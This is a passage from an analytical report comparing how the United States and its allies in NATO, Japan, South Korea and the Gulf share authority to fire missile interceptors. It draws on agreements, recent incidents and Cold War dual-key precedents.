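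NATO (2022) describes interceptors, sensors and sites as voluntary national contributions, while all the allies pay together for the command network. The Council therefore can't order a member to provide a battery. A member that provides one can attach conditions to its use, and can normally take it back.

### What Poland and Romania agreed to

The United States keeps land-based versions of the Aegis system at Redzikowo in Poland and Deveselu in Romania. It owns the interceptors and supplies the crews, and separate agreements with the two host countries set out who commands them.

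Poland signed its agreement first, in August 2008, for a planned site with ten large interceptors. The next year, President Barack Obama replaced that plan with one for smaller interceptors, so the two governments amended the agreement in July 2010. The amending text, reproduced in *Secretary Clinton's Remarks at the Ballistic Missile Defense Agreement Amendment Signing Ceremony* (still4hill, 2010), changed the description of the equipment but not the American right of command. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2011, according to *Oświadczenie rządowe z dnia 20 września 2011 r* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2011), a notice in Poland's official gazette.

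The command clause in Law Insider's Polish text, *Umowa między Rządem Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej a Rządem Stanów Zjednoczonych Ameryki*, gives the United States exclusive command and control of missile defence operations at the base. A Polish officer commands the base as a whole, but his listed duties are to advise on Polish law, deal with local authorities and help coordinate supplies, security and training. The United States must tell Poland which missiles the system is tracking, where they came from, where they are likely to land and when the system has engaged one. The two governments also consult regularly, and their working groups discuss advance plans for using the system.

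The United States needs Poland's consent for any test launch from the base, but not for a real interception. This makes sense because a test can wait for Poland's answer.

Polish officials can argue their case in the working groups, for example about where debris might fall, but the Americans need not accept it. The Polish government claimed more influence in the Sejm's *Druk nr 3752* (2010), the papers it sent to parliament for ratification, where it wrote that the agreement secured Poland a part in drawing up the rules for using the system. Unlike Canada, Poland has a written American commitment to defend it against ballistic missiles.

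Romania's agreement, signed in September 2011, is clearer about the link with NATO. Article VI of the US Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Romania* (2011) again gives the United States "exclusive command and control" of the system, but the arrangements for using the interceptors also go through the North Atlantic Council and its committees, where Romania has a seat. The equivalent article in the Polish agreement has no such step, probably because that agreement dates from before NATO made the defence of its European territory an alliance mission in 2010.

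| | Poland | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands missile defence operations | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| What the host learns | Tracks, origin, predicted impact and engagements | The same, and the United States must pass it on promptly |
| Consultation | Regular talks and working groups on advance plans | Regular talks, further talks at either side's request, and review in the Council |
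| What needs the host's consent | Test launches, and more American personnel than the agreed limit | More American personnel than the agreed limit |
| Major changes to the system | The United States notifies and consults Poland | The United States gives 30 days' notice, consults Romania and addresses its concerns |
| A right to stop a launch | None in the articles on command and use | None |

Romania can request consultations whenever it considers them necessary, including about the consequences of an interception launched from its soil. But the United States does not have to wait for the talks to end before firing. The surest way for Romania to stop launches from Deveselu is to end its agreement with the United States, which requires two years' written notice.

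The Romanian agreement is also meant to keep the host better informed. The United States must help train Romanian officers in missile defence command, and Romania has a liaison post at US European Command. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence announced that the detailed arrangements for that post had been signed. A liaison officer can warn Bucharest early about a change of plan and raise objections with the planners, but has no authority over the crew at Deveselu.

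Romania gave the United States exclusive command of the Deveselu site, but the United States can assign the site to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander, who then directs its American crew under rules approved by the Council. American command can therefore be compatible with NATO's own description of the system. In 2012 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then secretary-general, said that it would link allied interceptors "under NATO command and control", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to EUCOM's *Aegis Ashore Romania*, the site became operational under NATO's system on 12 May 2016.

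### Russian drones over Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the incursions had lasted from about 11:30 p.m. until 6:30 a.m.

Official statements establish most of the chain from tracking the drones to shooting them down. The operational command of the Polish armed forces announced that Polish and allied radars had tracked the drones, and that its commander, General Maciej Klisz, had decided to neutralise those that might be dangerous. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, said that Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s, an Italian radar aircraft, a NATO tanker aircraft and German Patriots had taken part. Tusk reported that three drones had certainly been shot down, and probably a fourth. The Dutch government confirmed that its pilots had shot down some of them.

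A Polish officer made the central decision about the drones over Poland, although allies supplied some of the sensors and weapons. The drones were slow enough for his staff to follow them, work out where they were heading and let them go if they seemed harmless. At 50 metres per second, a drone needs more than half an hour to cover 100 km. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request when it feels threatened. The North Atlantic Council met later that day, after the shooting was over.

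The governments did not explain how Klisz's decision reached the Dutch pilots, which could have been through the NATO centre at Uedem or directly from Polish controllers, or whether a Dutch officer had to approve it. They also did not publish a full list of which aircraft fired at which drone. This matters because one missile seems to have gone astray. A house in the village of Wyryki was badly damaged that night, though nobody was hurt, and a Polish minister, Tomasz Siemoniak, later said that everything pointed to a missile from a Polish aircraft. If the missile had come from a Dutch jet, the Polish government would have had to explain to the owners why an ally's weapon, fired on a Polish general's decision, had hit their home.

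### The Iranian missile, March 2026

NATO has disclosed much less about the interception of 4 March 2026. Turkey announced it first. The next day a spokesman for the Supreme Allied Commander's headquarters confirmed "NATO's successful intercept of a ballistic missile from Iran that targeted Türkiye", in a statement reproduced in *NATO Increases Alliance-Wide Ballistic Missile Defence Posture* (2026). Agence Europe's *Transatlantic alliance has strengthened its ballistic missile defence posture* identifies the spokesman as Colonel Martin O'Donnell.

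The confirmation credits the alliance as a whole with intercepting the missile. It establishes that the missile came from Iran and was aimed at Turkey, but not whose radar found it, who ordered the interception or whose interceptor hit it.

The available equipment allows a guess. American satellites usually detect a launch first, and the United States operates a missile defence radar at Kürecik, in eastern Turkey, which faces Iran. The interceptor could have come from one of the American destroyers that are based at Rota, in Spain, and patrol the Mediterranean, or from the Patriot battery that Spain has kept in southern Turkey for years. An American ship seems the likelier source because its interceptors reach much further, but this does not prove that one fired it.

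O'Donnell's statement gives more detail about the events around the interception. The air commander at Ramstein immediately raised the readiness of missile defence across the alliance. He recommended keeping it high until the threat from Iran's attacks subsided, and the Supreme Allied Commander agreed. The Council discussed the matter on 5 March, a day after the change in readiness.

| | Poland, September 2025 | Turkey, March 2026 |
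|---|---|---|
| Who detected the threat | Polish and allied radars | Not disclosed |
| Who authorised fire | The Polish operational commander | Not disclosed |
| Who fired | Polish and Dutch fighters | "NATO"; no country named |
| When the Council discussed it | The same day, after the drones had gone | The next day |
| Other gaps | How the order reached the Dutch pilots, and who hit what | Whether Turkish officers had any part in the decision |

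Both cases fit a system in which governments set the rules and officers act on them. The Turkish case is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because changing the level of readiness is a different decision from ordering a launch. The air commander may have authorised the shot as well, or a ship's captain may have fired under a standing American order and NATO may have adopted the result. An ally would need to know which happened to judge how much influence it has.

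### National restrictions

Even when the Council has approved common rules, a member can forbid its own forces to use some of them, a restriction NATO calls a national caveat. Some caveats come from parliaments. When the German parliament agreed to send Patriots to Turkey in December 2012, it ruled out using them to enforce a no-fly zone over Syria. Other caveats come from constitutional law. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. NATO leaves the decision to fire on a hijacked airliner to national authorities, so the rules can change at a border, as they can between Canada and the United States.

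Differences between national rules for ordinary air policing affect more engagements. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that some allies required a pilot to see a threat before firing, while others accepted radar data or a judgement based on the target's speed and direction. Suppose two fighters from different countries approach a drone in thick cloud, and only the second may fire on radar alone. If the first is a minute closer, the controller still has to send the second and lose that minute. The delay hardly matters if the drone is slow and over empty fields, but if it is a minute from a city, the first country's restriction determines whether it is stopped in time.

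National caveats probably matter less against ballistic missiles, since governments delegate authority most easily for those targets. But caveats can still limit where a battery may go and whom it may protect.

The drone incursion pushed the allies to reduce these differences. Two days later NATO began Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more aircraft and air defences from several countries to its eastern flank. Later that month Lithuania's parliament made it easier for the army to shoot down drones that enter the country. When NATO's military chiefs met in Riga at the end of September, officials said that members now agreed on how a country would be expected to respond to Russian aircraft, from tracking them to shooting them down. But the allies still had to work out specific authorities and rules of engagement, according to Defense One's *NATO members say they’re confident, mostly coordinated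 on how to deal with* (2025).

The need for agreement grew in 2026. NATO is rotating air and missile defence units through different countries, starting on the eastern flank, and each rotation can add another country's rules to the host's. The alliance's new air doctrine gives the units a common vocabulary. No common text removing the national caveats seems to be public, though the allies might well keep one secret. Even if defence ministries relax their orders, they can't overrule constitutional courts, so full agreement is unlikely.

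A commander who knows about a caveat early enough can plan around it, for instance by keeping restricted fighters away from the most exposed cities. Common rules also wouldn't make every pilot act alike. On 13 September 2025, Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone over Romania. The defence minister, Ionuț Moșteanu, said the pilots had permission to shoot it down but chose not to because of the danger to people and property.

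### Common rules or ownership

Supporters of NATO's arrangement can argue that it gives every member a say during planning, when it is most useful. Estonia has the same veto over a plan as the United States, and the American general who carries out the plan has to stay within it. An ally would have no chance to speak during a missile's ten-minute flight, but it can debate priorities, debris and alert levels for months beforehand. Canada has no comparable forum for ballistic missile defence and has to negotiate with a single, much stronger partner.

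The counter-argument is that if a veto stops the Council from agreeing on NATO's rules, the United States can still order its ships to fire under American command. It did so in April 2024, when USS Arleigh Burke, a destroyer based at Rota, helped shoot down Iranian missiles aimed at Israel, which is not a NATO member. A small ally that blocks a NATO plan therefore risks losing the alliance's protection without preventing any launches. The United States knows this when it negotiates the rules with smaller allies.

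A country that owns interceptors can also hold fire or deploy them elsewhere. The ships that protect southern Europe from Iranian missiles may be needed off Israel or in the Gulf at the same time, and the Council cannot order them back. Even perfect common rules can govern only how a commander uses the interceptors he has.

Host countries have some bargaining power too, because the United States needs European ports, bases and radar sites, and a host can set terms before it agrees. In 2011 Turkey accepted the Kürecik radar after insisting that its data go only to NATO members, a condition aimed at Israel. Outsiders can't easily check whether that condition has held. Hosts have much less bargaining power once the equipment is running, as the two years' notice in the Romanian agreement shows.

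The argument from ownership is the stronger one for ballistic missiles, because the United States owns most of the longer-range interceptors and the sensors that guide them. It is much weaker for drones and aircraft, because many allies have their own fighters, the targets are usually slow enough for a national commander to take part in the decision, and the country whose airspace they enter has a strong claim to decide, as Poland did.

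The balance could shift as Europeans buy their own weapons. Several allies already own Patriots, which can stop shorter-range missiles near the end of their flight. In December 2025 Germany put into service the first parts of Arrow 3, an Israeli system that was developed with American money and intercepts missiles above the atmosphere. A German government can now offer NATO, or withhold from it, a kind of interceptor that the alliance previously had to get from the United States. Romania and Estonia, which have nothing similar, would then have to persuade Germany as well as the United States.

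## Who decides in Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states

The United States makes a separate arrangement with each partner in Asia and the Gulf, where it has no counterpart to NATO. No council of allies therefore approves common rules of engagement, and each government has to settle with Washington how its interceptors will work beside American ones. Japanese law sets out the country's procedure for firing, but South Korea and the Gulf states have published very little about theirs.

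### Japan's interception law

Until 2005 Japanese law had no specific procedure for responding to a missile that arrived in peacetime. The prime minister could issue a defence operation order, but only after the government had recognised an armed attack or the clear danger of one. The order also needs approval from the Diet, Japan's parliament, normally in advance. A missile from North Korea takes roughly ten minutes to reach Japan, and in that time the government might not know whether it is facing an attack, a failed test or part of a satellite rocket.

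On 22 July 2005 Japan's Diet amended the Self-Defense Forces law to cover missile interception. The Japan Times Weekly's *Defense chief given intercept role* (2005) describes two ways to authorise an interception. If there are signs of an imminent launch, the defence chief (now the defence minister) asks the prime minister for permission to deploy the missile defences, which then fire at any missile that comes towards Japan. If there are no clear signs and no time to ask, the defence chief can order an interception under emergency guidelines that the prime minister has already approved.

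According to Japan's Ministry of Defense in *Development of Legislation for Peace and Security and the Self-Defense Forces (SDF)*, the Cabinet approved the emergency procedure in 2007, and an order under it lasts for a fixed period. Units may destroy a missile only over Japan or the high seas, and only when it is actually flying towards Japan. The law also requires a report to the Diet.

Under both routes the prime minister delegates authority in advance, so he or she does not approve individual shots. If there were signs of a launch, the prime minister may have given approval only a few days before the missile arrives. Under the emergency procedure that approval could be years old, although the minister's own order has to be more recent.

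Japan's government planned to keep an interception order permanently in force because North Korea's mobile launchers make signs of a launch hard to spot, according to The Japan News' *Japan to make missile interception a standing order* (2016). The new defence minister, Tomomi Inada, issued an order on 8 August 2016 without mentioning any sign of a launch. The broadcaster NHK expected her to renew it every three months, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Japan military on alert to destroy N. Korea missile* (2016). Renewal gives a minister four chances a year to change or drop the order, but after several years it could easily become a formality. The government does not usually announce renewals, so outsiders can't easily check whether an order is in force on a given day.

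When a standing order is in place, the main question left during an attack is where the missile will land. On 29 August 2017, a North Korean missile crossed Japan's northern island of Hokkaido about seven minutes after launch. The government warned the public within about four minutes but did not try to intercept the missile, because its forces had calculated that it would land in the Pacific. Whether the order applied therefore depended largely on the point of impact predicted by software.

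The interception law would not cover a missile that flew over Japan on its way to the American island of Guam. Japan could fire at that missile only if the government decided that the attack on the United States threatened Japan's own survival and issued a defence operation order. North Korea has put the flight time to Guam at about 18 minutes. An American destroyer could fire straight away under American orders, but a Japanese destroyer beside it, tracking the same missile on a similar Aegis display, would have to hold fire unless the Japanese government had made its decision earlier in the crisis.

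### What Japan gets from the United States

Japan has eight Aegis destroyers to intercept missiles high up and Patriot batteries to intercept them near the ground. A national command network connects them, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense*. But Japan has no missile-warning satellites in service and relies on American ones for the first sign of a launch.

The curve of the Earth makes this warning more valuable to Japan than to South Korea. A radar at sea level can see a distant object only if the object is at least this high:

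*Minimum height in metres ≈ (distance in kilometres ÷ 4.12)²*

The formula allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere and ignores mountains. A missile launched 300 km from a South Korean radar comes into view at a height of about 5 km, perhaps half a minute into its flight. For a radar in Japan, 1,000 km away, the missile must first climb to about 59 km, which could take well over a minute. A satellite can detect the engine flame sooner.

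Japan has had trouble with this dependence. On 4 April 2009 the government announced a North Korean launch that had not happened, after officers passed on a stray radar signal as if satellites had confirmed it. It withdrew the announcement about five minutes later. When North Korea did launch a rocket on 13 April 2012, the American satellite warning reached Tokyo almost immediately, but officials waited for Japan's own radars to confirm it. The rocket broke up before those radars could see it. More than 20 minutes after the launch, the government was still telling local authorities that it had not confirmed one. Japan fired no interceptor in either case, but the delay in 2012 would have lasted the whole flight of a real missile.

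The United States also keeps sensors in Japan. In 2015 the two governments stressed the importance of keeping a second American X-band radar there, a type that tracks missiles precisely, and of basing two more missile defence destroyers in the country (Garamone, 2015). *The Guidelines for Japan-U.S. Defense Cooperation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2015), which the two governments adopted that April, provides for exchanging launch data in real time. Japanese forces have primary responsibility for defending Japan against ballistic missiles, and American forces support them. Each side acts through its own chain of command.

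The guidelines create no legal obligations, so they do not require an American captain to fire at a missile bound for Osaka or to ask Tokyo before firing.

The two forces have continued to work on their data links. They ran their first joint missile defence testbed at Yokota Air Base in November 2025 (Tobler, 2025, *Japan, US Conduct Groundbreaking Missile Defense Testbed*) and scheduled a simulated joint defence exercise for February 2026 (Japan Joint Staff Office, 2026, *Regarding the FY 2025 Japan–U.S. Joint Integrated Air and Missile Defense*). California Insider reports that their defence ministers agreed in May 2026 to improve data-sharing for missile defence.

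Japan and the United States have also reorganised their commands. Japan set up a Joint Operations Command over all its services on 24 March 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense secretary announces US Forces Japan's upgrade to joint force command* (2025). Once the minister has ordered interceptions, this command's chief directs all the destroyers and batteries, which the head of the air defence command used to do. Exactly a year later, the Pentagon separated US Forces Japan from the Fifth Air Force, with which it had shared a commander for more than 60 years. US Forces Japan is now meant to be a "warfighting headquarters", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Splits Combined US Forces Japan Forces and 5th Air Force*.

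These changes make it easier for the two headquarters to work together, but they give neither country authority over the other's interceptors. In January 2023 Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, told the Diet that he was not considering sharing command authority with the United States or transferring it. Koichi Isobe, a retired Japanese general, quotes the statement in CSIS's *Japan’s Perspective on Command and Control Issues in the Japan-U.S. Alliance*. According to Arab News Japan, the government's spokesman later confirmed that the new joint command would not come under American control. U.S. Forces Japan describes "two independent command structures", linked by a small liaison team in Tokyo.

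Separate chains of command preserve Japan's control but can waste interceptors. Suppose a Japanese and an American destroyer are tracking the same two missiles, and each has time to fire at only one. If each crew picks a target at random, they will pick the same one half the time, and the other missile will get through. They may do worse if they use similar software, since it may rank the same missile as the greater threat on both ships. Isobe recommends a common picture of the battle and a joint targeting board, largely because Japan is acquiring missiles that can strike enemy territory. A common picture would also help with interception, and neither country would have to give up command, provided the crews had agreed beforehand how to divide the targets.

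### South Korea and the battery at Seongju

South Korea has accepted the kind of combined command that Kishida ruled out. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Seoul commands its own forces in peacetime, while Washington retains operational control in wartime. This is slightly simplified, because the American general who heads the combined command takes direction from both governments.

The United States and South Korea each operate missile defences in South Korea. The best-known American unit is a THAAD battery at Seongju, in the south-east. It belongs to the US Army's 35th Air Defense Artillery Brigade, according to the Department of Defense. South Korea has its own Patriots and a domestic system, Cheongung-II, that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. The country has also developed L-SAM, which intercepts them at higher altitudes.

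The South Korean government has had some influence over whether the THAAD battery could operate from Seongju, as host governments do in Europe. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in discovered that four launchers had entered the country without anyone telling him, and he suspended their installation for an environmental review. He let the installation go ahead that September, after a North Korean nuclear test. No published agreement lets a South Korean president stop the battery from launching an interceptor. The battery is more than 200 km from Seoul, too far south to protect the capital.

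The Americans can also move the battery. All six launchers left Seongju in the early hours of 3 March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, according to *THAAD Battery Returns to Full Operational Status in Seongju* (Kim, 2026). The Washington Post reported that parts of the system were going to the Middle East. In April General Xavier Brunson, who commands US forces in Korea, denied that any THAAD system had left the peninsula, but said that munitions were waiting to go (The Korea Times, 2026). Some launchers had moved to Osan air base, south of Seoul, and all six were back at Seongju by late June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All Six THAAD Launchers at USFK Seongju Base Have 'Returned'*. Brunson's denial may well be accurate, but if the munitions included THAAD interceptors, the battery had fewer to fire even if it never left the country.

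South Korea's government decides where to put the interceptors it owns and how many to keep, and in peacetime its own officers command them. Ju Hyung Kim recommends this approach to Canada in Modern Diplomacy's *Canada and the Golden Dome Debate*, arguing that it combines national control with the ability to work alongside American systems. That is a fair description of peacetime, but in a war the American-led combined command would direct many South Korean units, and a South Korean battery could take its orders from that headquarters. The two governments have not published who there could order the battery to fire, or what its crew may do without permission.

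The South Korean government wants to end American control in wartime. Under plans agreed in 2018, a Korean general would lead the combined command, with an American deputy. Stars and Stripes reports that in July 2026 the two governments appeared to disagree on whether to set a year for the transfer before South Korea had completed and tested certain capabilities, including its long-range interceptor, the L-SAM. Brunson had already warned against letting "political expediency" get ahead of these conditions. A working L-SAM would give Seoul a high-altitude defence that Washington couldn't send to another war, and would remove one American argument for delay.

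South Korea would still use American satellite warning, although its radars are close enough to find most North Korean missiles without it. Without the warning, it would mainly have less time to decide. For example, a missile might arrive 270 seconds after launch, and the interceptor might need 60 seconds to reach it. If satellite warning helps the radar get a good track within 60 seconds of launch, 150 seconds remain for the decision. If the radar has to search by itself and takes 90 seconds, 120 remain. A supervisor who spends 5 seconds on each track could then check 24 tracks instead of 30. That difference could matter a lot in a large raid, though it would hardly matter against one missile.

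As the two countries integrate their equipment, ownership of an interceptor becomes a weaker guide to who shapes the decision to fire it. American forces in Korea have been upgrading their systems so that a Patriot can fire on data from the THAAD radar before its own radar has detected the target, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Is the USFK Upgrading the THAAD System?*. Both systems are American, so the upgrade does not change who commands them. But if Korean batteries one day fired on the same data, a Korean officer would approve a launch based on a track produced by American radar and software.

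### The air defence cell in Qatar

The Gulf states have bought large numbers of American interceptors. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates own THAAD and Patriot batteries, while Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain own Patriots. American crews operate additional batteries at bases in the region. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, the main American air base in Qatar, and American and Qatari Patriot crews both launched interceptors. President Trump said they had shot down 13 and let the last one go because it was heading somewhere harmless. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base.

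On 12 January 2026 the United States and its regional partners opened an air defence cell at Al Udeid, staffed by personnel from several countries. CENTCOM's *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar* (2026) describes it as a coordination cell, although its name includes "operations". (CENTCOM is the American command for the Middle East.) The staff plan exercises, run drills, respond to contingencies and pass on threat warnings, according to JNS. They work inside a larger air operations centre where 17 countries already have representatives. In 2025 the US Army had opened separate air defence command posts with Qatar and with Bahrain.

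Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said the cell would improve how countries "coordinate and share air and missile defense responsibilities" (Breaking Defense, 2026). That could mean dividing the airspace among countries in advance, or handing a target from one country's battery to another's during an attack. He did not say that an officer in the cell could order another country's battery to fire.

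National commanders therefore presumably still decide alone when to fire, under orders from their own governments. They would also decide which places to defend first, how many interceptors to fire at each missile and whether to act on a neighbour's track. These decisions also affect neighbouring states. If one state lets a missile pass because it will land across the border, its neighbour has less time to stop it. The cell could agree on a procedure for such cases beforehand, but nobody has published one.

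Gulf states also depend on the United States for warning. Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha on 9 September 2025. Qatar's prime minister said his country's radars had not detected the attack and that an American official had called ten minutes after it began. Trump said he had told his envoy to alert Qatar, but that the message came too late. A shared cell can save the time a telephone call takes, but the Americans still choose which warnings to share through it.

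### The F-15Es shot down over Kuwait

The cell had existed for seven weeks when Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the jets were supporting the American campaign against Iran and went down just after 7 a.m. local time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait's defence ministry had already reported the incident that day, according to Jennings (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*.

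Later reports point to a fighter rather than the ground battery that the phrase "air defences" suggests. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) and other reports said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. It may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Air Data News traces the account to Air & Space Forces Magazine and The Wall Street Journal, whose sources had been briefed on preliminary findings, so the many later reports add little independent support. The damage to one jet seemed to fit a missile from behind, Air Data News reports, but a missile from the ground could also approach from there. When that report appeared, neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible.

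The two militaries said they were investigating, but neither seems to have published findings or explained how Kuwaiti crews were supposed to recognise American aircraft. A fighter pilot can identify aircraft using the usual radio queries and flight corridors, with help from ground controllers, and by sight at short range. Any of these could have failed. An F-15E flies several times faster than a typical attack drone, so the pilot may have mistaken the jets for the Iranian aircraft that CENTCOM mentions rather than for drones, but this is a guess.

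It is not known whether automation played a part. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days after the incident, used it to discuss the dangers of automated weapons, but the piece is a commentary and does not establish that software caused the mistake. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, automatic fire is unlikely, because the pilot would have launched the missiles himself. Software could still have misled him, for example by marking the jets as hostile on his display, much as Patriot software mislabelled a British Tornado in 2003. If a ground battery fired instead, it could have been in automatic mode.

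To settle this, an inquiry would have to establish what the pilot saw, who cleared him to fire and under which weapons control order, and whether the F-15Es were answering radio queries. It should also examine whether the cell in Qatar knew the American jets' positions and could pass them on. CENTCOM's January announcement mentioned joint command posts with Qatar and Bahrain but none with Kuwait.

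The incident also shows that a smaller ally's control over its own weapons can endanger American forces, a risk that debates about such allies tend to overlook. Kuwait destroyed three American jets by mistake, and there is no public sign that an American officer had a chance to stop it. The United States therefore has its own reasons to want common identification procedures and a say in how its partners use their weapons, especially when its aircraft share their airspace during a raid.

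### How the three arrangements compare

Of the three, only Japan sets out its advance authorisation in a public law. South Korean and Gulf crews almost certainly have advance orders too, since many of the missiles they face would arrive within minutes, but outsiders can't tell what those orders allow.

| | Japan | South Korea | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the sensors | Japan owns radars and ships. The United States owns the warning satellites and has radars in Japan. | South Korea owns radars and ships. The United States owns the THAAD radar and the warning satellites. | Each state owns its radars. The United States adds satellites and other sensors. |
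| Who owns the interceptors | Japan owns those on its destroyers and in its Patriot batteries. American ships carry their own. | The United States owns THAAD and some Patriots. South Korea owns its Patriots, Cheongung-II and L-SAM. | Each state owns its batteries and fighters. The United States has its own in the region. |
| Who may fire | Japanese units under Japan's joint command, and American units under American command | Each country's units under its own command in peacetime. In war, an American-led combined command directs many Korean units. | Apparently each country's forces under national orders. The cell in Qatar has no announced power to order fire. |
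| What was authorised in advance | The defence minister's order, with the prime minister's approval or under a procedure he or she approved earlier | Not public | Not public |

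## Ways to give a smaller ally a part in the decision

No published agreement in Europe, Asia or the Gulf lets a host country approve or stop a particular launch of an American interceptor, and Canada has no such right over the interceptors in Alaska and California. An ally that wants a bigger part can ask for a role at the moment of launch, or for influence over the rules, staff, equipment and software that shape the launch beforehand. The most demanding arrangement, in which both countries must consent, dates from the 1950s, when the United States began placing nuclear weapons with its allies.

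### Consent by both countries: Thor missiles in Britain

If both countries must consent to each launch, the weapon cannot be fired until the ally's officer turns a key or enters a code. The ally can be sure that nobody will fire without its agreement, but the defence can fail if the officer is slow, undecided or out of contact.

Britain had an arrangement like this for Thor, an American nuclear missile with a range of about 3,700 km, meant for attacking the Soviet Union. The United States wanted its own servicemen to run the sites, but the British government resisted because of political pressure at home, according to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. Royal Air Force crews therefore operated the 60 missiles while Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead,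 so either government could physically prevent a nuclear attack with a Thor. Similar missiles in Italy and Turkey came under NATO's supreme commander instead (Twigg and Scott, 2000).

American bombers also flew from British bases, but Britain had only a promise of consultation over their use. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group in Washington, has published documents on these arrangements. In December 1950, President Harry Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he would consult Britain before using the atomic bomb unless the United States was under attack, but he refused to put this in writing. In 1952 the two governments announced that any use of the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which left the United States room to act alone. The Murphy-Dean agreement of 1958, named after its two negotiators,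 added procedures for a call between the president and the prime minister if circumstances allowed one. The United States still refused Britain a veto because it might have to retaliate quickly.

*A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) traces the 1958 agreement partly to pressure from the British parliament. Planners knew how much the agreement depended on warning. They wrote in a 1958 *Aide Memoire* that leaders had to be able to decide within the expected period of radar warning, and that "different arrangements will of course be needed" once ballistic missiles became the main threat.

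### Nuclear air defence in Canada

Canada's experience is closer to modern missile defence, because its nuclear weapons were for shooting down bombers. From the end of 1963 to 1984, Canadian forces had American warheads for Bomarc, a long-range surface-to-air missile, and for Genie, an unguided rocket carried by Voodoo fighters. In *The Missing Essential Part*, Maloney (2014) explains that planners wanted to stop Soviet bombers as far from their targets as possible, which pushed the interceptions north, over Canada.

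By the time of the Cuban missile crisis, Canada had five Voodoo squadrons and two Bomarc squadrons but no agreement on warheads, because John Diefenbaker's government had delayed it. Maloney describes three emergency plans: the Americans could fly in complete weapons during a crisis, they could send their own nuclear-armed fighters to defend Canada, or Canada could store incomplete weapons, with a "missing essential part" kept in the United States until an attack seemed near.

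That last plan would have let Diefenbaker say that Canada had no working nuclear weapons, but it left little time. The C-124 transports that carried American warheads cruised at about 370 km/h, so a part stored 500 km away would have spent about 80 minutes in the air before anyone could fit it. In 1965 tests off the West Coast, tactical warning of bombers was 45 to 50 minutes, according to NORAD/CONAD's official history (1966). Unless both governments had acted on earlier signs, the part could easily have arrived after the bombers.

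Diefenbaker's government fell in February 1963 in a dispute over these weapons, and his successor, Lester Pearson, signed an agreement that August. *Canada's H-Bombs* (The Press, 1963) reports that both countries had to agree before anyone fired the weapons, and that the United States kept custody of the warheads. Pearson said that if Canada wanted to repudiate the agreement, "we would write another Note". The first warheads reached North Bay, Ontario, late on New Year's Eve, a day after President Lyndon Johnson authorised the shipment. The Canadian government had expected them eventually but was slightly surprised by the timing, according to *Canada's Bomarc Missiles*.

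| | What the United States could physically prevent | What the ally could physically prevent | What rested on promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain | Arming the warhead | Launching the missile | How the two leaders would consult |
| American bombers in Britain | Any attack | Nothing, short of blocking the runways | The "joint decision" on using the bases |
| Bomarcs and Genies in Canada | Releasing the warheads for use | Firing them | That Canadian crews would follow the agreed procedures once they had live weapons |
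| American nuclear-armed fighters over Canada | Any use | Almost nothing | Rules of engagement that both governments had approved |

In Canada's case, the United States also depended on a promise. Once a Canadian Voodoo had taken off with a live Genie, American custodians on the ground had no obvious way to stop its crew from firing.

Canada's consent probably covered the release of nuclear weapons to NORAD and not each shot. With 45 minutes' warning, two governments might agree to the release, but they could not then discuss every bomber. The National Security Archive mentions "more specific understandings" with Canada on the use of NORAD's nuclear air defence weapons. Canada Declassified lists a file titled *Prime Minister's Letter of Timely Authorization to Commander-In-Chief NORAD*. The title suggests that the prime minister could quickly give NORAD's commander authority, but it is weak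 evidence of how much he authorised or when.

The Bomarc launch control circuits at the base in La Macaza, Quebec, also had a fault that made them switch between control centres without any action by the human controllers, according to *Canada's Bomarc Missiles*. The two countries discussed the fault at length. In any modern version of a key, if the ally's right to consent depends on a circuit or a program, the ally needs to know that nothing can bypass it.

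### Two keys for an interceptor, or a right to stop it

Requiring both countries to consent need not take twice as long as requiring one, because a Canadian and an American officer can study the same track together. But it does make it more likely that a real threat goes unanswered. If each officer has a 95% chance of approving a response in time, independently of the other, the chance that both do is only about 90%.

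Requiring two officers to approve a launch should reduce mistaken launches. If each would wrongly approve firing on 10% of harmless objects, and their judgements are independent, both would approve firing on only 1%. If they rely on the same screen and label, the figure could stay close to 10%. A second key therefore protects against mistakes mainly when the second officer has her own evidence.

If the ally has a right to stop a launch, the interceptor fires unless the ally objects, so a broken telephone line doesn't leave a city undefended. The ally can prevent a mistake if its officer notices it in time, but it can't make the stronger partner fire. If time is short, the ally may have no real chance to object.

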